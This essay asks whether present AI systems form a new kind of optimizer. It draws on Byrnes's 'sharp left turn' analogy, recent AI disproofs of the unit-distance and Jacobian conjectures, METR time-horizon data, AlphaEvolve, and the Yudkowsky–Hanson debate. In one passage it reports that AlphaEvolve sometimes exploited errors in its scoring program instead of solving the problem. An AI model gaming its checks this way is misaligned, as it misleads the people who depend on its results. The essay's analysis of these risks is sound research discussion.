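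Byrnes is right that Pope can't show that AI has already had its cultural leap by pointing out that models take in a lot of human knowledge. A student can learn a great deal from a library without adding anything to it. In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models could often tell good ideas from bad ones but couldn't make those judgments last. Scientists can remove an idea from the next edition of a textbook when they discover it is wrong, and he saw nothing similar in those models.

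### The designer who left

Byrnes proposes replacing evolution with a fictional demigod called Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wrote the learning algorithm for the human brain and added drives such as hunger and pain. She tested a few groups of people in Africa, made some adjustments and left them alone until 2025. Ev stands for the programmers who will build a future AI, and learning within a lifetime stands for the AI's training. Her absence stands for a period in which AI systems work things out for themselves, without people understanding and approving every step.

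Ev has also designed wasps and trees, and she checks on each species after 5,000 generations, or about 100,000 years for humans. Byrnes assumes that this is too short for much further evolution. Humans surprised her the most. They went from stone tools to nuclear weapons while she was away, even though nobody gave them bigger brains or better lessons.

Pope's main objection does not apply to the story, because the story contains no wasteful outer search. The story also counts against his view of culture as a one-time gain. Byrnes is confident that if Ev left for another 100,000 years, she would be even more shocked when she returned, because people would have kept producing, selecting and building on ideas.

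Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the change from AI that improves when people upgrade it to AI that keeps learning by itself. He explained in a discussion with a reader that he did not mean AI systems designing better AI systems. That would correspond to early humans breeding more intelligent children, which they did not do. Such continued learning adds a third route to Pope's two, although an AI that learned this way might well use both of the others.

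The reader expected progress to stay gradual, and cited Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for training rises with the twentieth power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much. Byrnes answered that the estimate applies to making existing kinds of models larger, while he was talking about a different kind of learning. His answer is fair, but it leaves him without a trend to extrapolate.

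Because Ev is away for so long, the story also hides how slowly things changed. If she had come back after 80,000 years, she would have found people in more parts of the world, with better tools, but no farms, writing or cities. People could already learn from one another and build on what they learned, yet most of the period passed before they developed these things. They were few and scattered and had no written records, whereas AI systems could run as many copies and share what they learn almost instantly. That is a good reason to expect AI to be faster, but it comes from facts about computers, not from the story.

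Byrnes is unsure how sharp the turn would be. It might happen within a single training run with a better learning algorithm, as AlphaZero's playing strength rose quickly during training, but he thinks a more gradual turn is more likely, perhaps over a couple of years.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* suggests measuring "slack" instead of arguing about analogies. Slack is its term for the gap between Ev's visits, meaning how much an inner learner can do before the outer process corrects it. One could try to measure slack in AI by counting the steps a model takes between rewards. A reader objected that this would not settle the dispute, because Soares and Yudkowsky would expect trouble even with little slack. Measuring slack would not settle the question of speed either, since a system can go uncorrected for a long time without learning anything.

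Byrnes's version of the sharp left turn is more defensible than Soares's because it is based on a specific ability that humans have and an AI could acquire. It is also easier to test, because researchers can leave a group of AI systems to work on a problem and later check whether the systems have kept their good ideas, dropped their bad ones and used the results to make further progress.

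## Whether present AI systems are a third kind of optimizer

Researchers can now check the forecast of a third optimizer against existing machines. Generality and accumulation, the two tests that exclude most animal brains, apply to AI as well. A successor to human thought should also be faster than people and able to work without them.

Every optimizer depends on what its maker produced, but it can still count as independent if it no longer needs its maker to do the optimizing. For example, natural selection produced the human brain, yet people can have new ideas without further genetic change. By the same standard, an AI could learn from every book ever written and still count as independent, unless people had to keep thinking for it, such as by choosing its problems or separating its good results from its bad ones.

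The answer also depends on what "AI" refers to. Gradient descent is an optimizer that searches for good parameters. A trained model in use is another optimizer, which searches for a proof, a program or a plan, usually while its parameters stay fixed. Both are part of a larger system of computers, testing software, companies and researchers, which is also an optimizer.

| Test | Gradient descent | A trained model at work | Models, tools and people together |
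|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Wide | Wide but uneven | Wide |
| Accumulation | Within a training run | Mostly within one task | Across years |
| Speed | No human equivalent | Faster on many tasks with checkable answers | Faster than people alone, by a disputed amount |
| Independence | People set its target and supply its data | Hours or days at a time | People are part of it |

Gradient descent is less likely to be a third kind of optimizer than the trained model or the whole system. The same method trains models of language, images and proteins, but people choose which error it reduces and when it stops. In this respect it resembles animal breeding, which is also a powerful search that people direct.

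### Two conjectures

The most striking evidence of generality comes from mathematics. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The company was testing a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's open questions, and had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem.

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős rescaled the grid to get n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than linearly. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ greater than zero and infinitely many n.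 The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with a series of more complicated number systems, using known theorems in number theory. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians give a shorter proof and their opinions of the result. Sawin, one of the nine, explains why the idea was easy to miss. The obvious way to generalize the grid is to pick one other number system and take larger and larger sets of points from it. Every such system gives Erdős's old result, so there seems to be no reason to try a series of them. The model kept the size limit fixed and let the number system grow. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had thought of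 doing this while looking for a counterexample, but found it daunting and knew that such attempts often fail.

Thomas Bloom thought a human solver would have had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to refute what Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the right part of number theory. He considered this combination unlikely. A model that can draw on some knowledge of nearly every field and keep working on unpromising ideas meets these conditions more easily than any one person.

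Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's counterexample. Nobody had a reason to assemble them. She also warns that one success does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

In July, Anthropic's model Fable helped to find a counterexample to another old conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. It implied that if such a map never sends two very close points to the same place, it never sends two distant points to the same place either. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, presents a map in three dimensions that meets this condition but sends three different points to the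 same place. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

Anyone who knows some algebra can check the example quickly, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it by computer the day it was announced (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Finding it was much harder. Tao counts 1,299 coefficients that must all vanish, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so brute force would probably have failed.

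An AI found this example before mathematicians explained its structure geometrically. The map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic polynomial usually splits into three linear factors, so it can be written as such a product in three ways, and three inputs can therefore have the same output.

These results show more than skill at a narrow game, but a model's abilities still vary by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on an index of mathematical ability but 164 on the software index, three points behind Fable 5.1. That gap is nearly as large as Astra's four-point lead over OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the overall index. Today's models pass the generality test far more convincingly than a beaver does, but their weaknesses differ from model to model.

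### Time horizons and real work

METR gives the same tasks to AI models and to skilled people. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the people METR tested.

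A model with a time horizon of 27 hours might finish a task in ten minutes or in three days, because the horizon does not measure how fast the model works. Direct figures for working speed are scarcer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives about 40 minutes per task for the model on a set of computer-use tasks, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 65.7 to 72.6 percent. Levent Alpöge, who announced the Jacobian counterexample, wrote that Fable had been working during the World Cup final. Comparing the length of the match with the decades the conjecture stood would greatly exaggerate the speed-up, because mathematicians did not work on the problem continuously and nobody reports Fable's unsuccessful attempts.

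The horizons themselves are also uncertain, more so than their growth trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

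Multiplying task length by the same factor also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reexamined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. This undermines comparisons that include the early years of the chart. It matters less for the growth since March 2025, which began above that range.

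More importantly, most real jobs are unlike METR's tasks, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as self-contained and well specified. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor, and an experienced employee who knows the project may need much less time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates derived from METR's chart with measurements from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

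In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six recent models by hand on work done by staff at the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

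The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also chose their own output over better human work, which is a serious weakness in any system meant to improve by selecting the best of its own results.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) suggest in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI systems do better on benchmarks than on real work because benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for them. But the scores on real work are rising too. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent, so Anthropic's next version did much better within a month.

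The two kinds of test are compatible. AI is often faster than people when a computer can quickly check the answer. When someone has to read the work, find its mistakes and send it back, the model's writing speed hardly matters compared with the total time it takes to get an acceptable result.

### Evolution with a language model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, shows how AI can build on its own products. It combines language models with artificial selection:

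1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores any version.
2. AlphaEvolve takes earlier versions from a database and shows them, with their scores, to a language model.
3. The model proposes changes to the program.
4. A computer runs the new version and scores it.
5. The database keeps promising versions, including some that differ from the current leader, and the cycle repeats.

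AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method, which applies a 1969 technique twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and improved on it on about a fifth.

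AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models that proposes its changes, by 1 percent. This is a real but very small case of a product improving its producer. About 70 such savings in a row would halve the training time, but later ones would presumably be harder to find.

Like Darwinian evolution, the loop has a population, inheritance and selection. Its mutations aren't blind, however, because the language model was trained on an enormous amount of human code and suggests changes that a programmer might try. The results got worse when the developers removed the evolutionary loop or used only a small language model, which suggests that both selection and human knowledge improved the results.

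AlphaEvolve passes the accumulation test within a single problem, since later programs can build on earlier ones. But a discovery about multiplying matrices does not make it better at scheduling computers. It also depends on a person to write the program that scores its solutions. When DeepMind researchers and Tao later tried it on 67 mathematical problems, it sometimes exploited errors in the scoring program instead of solving the problem. Natural selection has no separate scoring program to exploit, because its only test is survival.

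### Learning after training

A system could carry more from one problem to the next if its model kept changing as it worked. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) took a step in this direction with a method that adjusts the language model's parameters during its attempts at one problem, so that it learns from earlier attempts, whereas AlphaEvolve's model stays fixed while the programs improve. The new method used an openly available model and cost only a few hundred dollars per problem. It slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's result for another of Erdős's problems and wrote some programs for graphics processors that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best.

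The method is meant to produce one excellent answer to one problem, not a model that is better at everything. General improvement is harder because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, let a model write its own training material from passages of text. The model learned facts from the passages, but repeated updates made it forget facts it had learned earlier.

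In January 2025, Byrnes thought that public models did not have all three of generation, selection and open-ended accumulation, but part of his case is already out of date. He wrote in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture by itself, and OpenAI's model settled one about 16 months later. The model also seems to have had some of the unaided judgment that Byrnes attributes to mathematicians. Arul Shankar, who read the record of its reasoning for Alon and colleagues, found that it moved quickly through a wide range of ideas and then pursued the crucial one methodically.

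Byrnes's point about accumulation has held up better. He wrote that models could accumulate knowledge only within a limited stretch of text or when people trained them. Agents can now save notes for later sessions, and experimental models can update themselves, but neither amounts to a scientific literature that improves with each generation. His judgment is still roughly right about what a single model retains, but it needs revising on selection, especially in mathematics.

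People and AI systems together do accumulate knowledge. The proof about unit distances used earlier work by number theorists such as Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. According to *Counterexample Machines*, mathematicians adapted the proof's construction within days to settle a related, half-century-old conjecture about sums and products. Their paper, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), cites the remarks by Alon and colleagues. Future models can train on all of these papers, so knowledge passes from people to AI, back to people and on to the next AI.

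This exchange works less well if AI does not record where its ideas come from. Wood complained that the model's paper did not cite closely related work. A person who omitted such work probably would not have known about it, but a language model may have learned from the papers it omits.

### Who chooses the problems

How independent AI looks depends on the time span considered. According to Tim Gowers, the unit distance problem was the first famous open problem (famous at least among mathematicians he knows) that AI had solved without human intervention after being given the question. The model passed the test of independence for the length of that task.

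People contributed both before and after the model worked on the problem. Erdős posed the question, other people collected his problems, and OpenAI chose to test its model on them. Mathematicians then checked the proof and simplified it. The original argument required control over many prime numbers at once, and Sawin noticed that controlling one was enough. Daniel Litt contrasts mathematicians, whose curiosity leads them to study a few questions deeply, with AI systems, whose best independent work has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

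The Jacobian result had a similar division of labor. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem. Fable's contribution still counts, since supervisors suggest problems to brilliant students all the time. But students eventually choose their own problems, and a field progresses partly because its members learn which questions are worth asking.

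METR tested something close to this skill by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

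Such boundaries may move quickly, as Gowers's first reaction shows. At first he mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky. He proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and guessed that this one needed few. But he doubted that people would keep an advantage on harder proofs for long, and expected AI to produce solutions soon that nobody could explain away.

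For now, the whole system, which still includes people, is the only candidate that clearly passes the tests of generality, accumulation and speed. That makes present AI look more like a powerful addition to human culture, as writing was, than a separate third optimizer. Unlike writing, though, AI can solve some problems by itself, and it already does some of the work of improving AI. The classification would change if AI systems could choose worthwhile problems, judge the results and train their successors without people.

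### What Yudkowsky and Hanson expected

In 2008, Yudkowsky was thinking of a hand-coded program and Hanson of brain emulations, so neither expected the leading AI systems to be very large neural networks trained on human text.

Yudkowsky was right that machine intelligence would not have to wait for scientists to copy a brain, and that fairly simple algorithms could produce ability in many areas. In 2017, he cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that Hanson had underestimated what a good architecture could do. The program became better at Go than any human after three days of playing against itself, but Go, like chess, was a favorable example.

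Nobody programmed today's abilities by hand, and the builders do not understand in detail how their models work. Progress has also required huge amounts of data and computing power. Several companies have released a long series of improving models, and no single project has leapt ahead from obscurity. On Epoch's overall index, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. Time horizons have doubled every few months, which is very fast but still slow enough for people to watch it happen.

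Hanson was wrong about brain emulation, which is still far from working for a human brain, and he badly underestimated machine learning. In 2012, he reported that AI researchers he had asked typically thought that over twenty years their fields had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. He inferred that the rest could take centuries.

He was more accurate about what a capable mind would need. In 2008, he defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because he thought intelligence depended heavily on knowing a great deal. Language models support this idea, though they acquire their knowledge through gradient descent instead of manual entry.

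He was also mostly right that many competing groups would share the gains. Rival companies have stayed close, and published discoveries spread quickly. But sharing has limits. METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If AI greatly speeds up a company's research and the company keeps the resulting methods secret, its lead could grow in the way Yudkowsky feared.

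The record so far therefore favors Hanson on who would build AI and how its benefits would spread, and Yudkowsky on what kind of machine would come first. It is weaker evidence about the leap itself, because Yudkowsky expected the leap only after an AI could improve itself with little human help, and no AI has yet run its own development without people.
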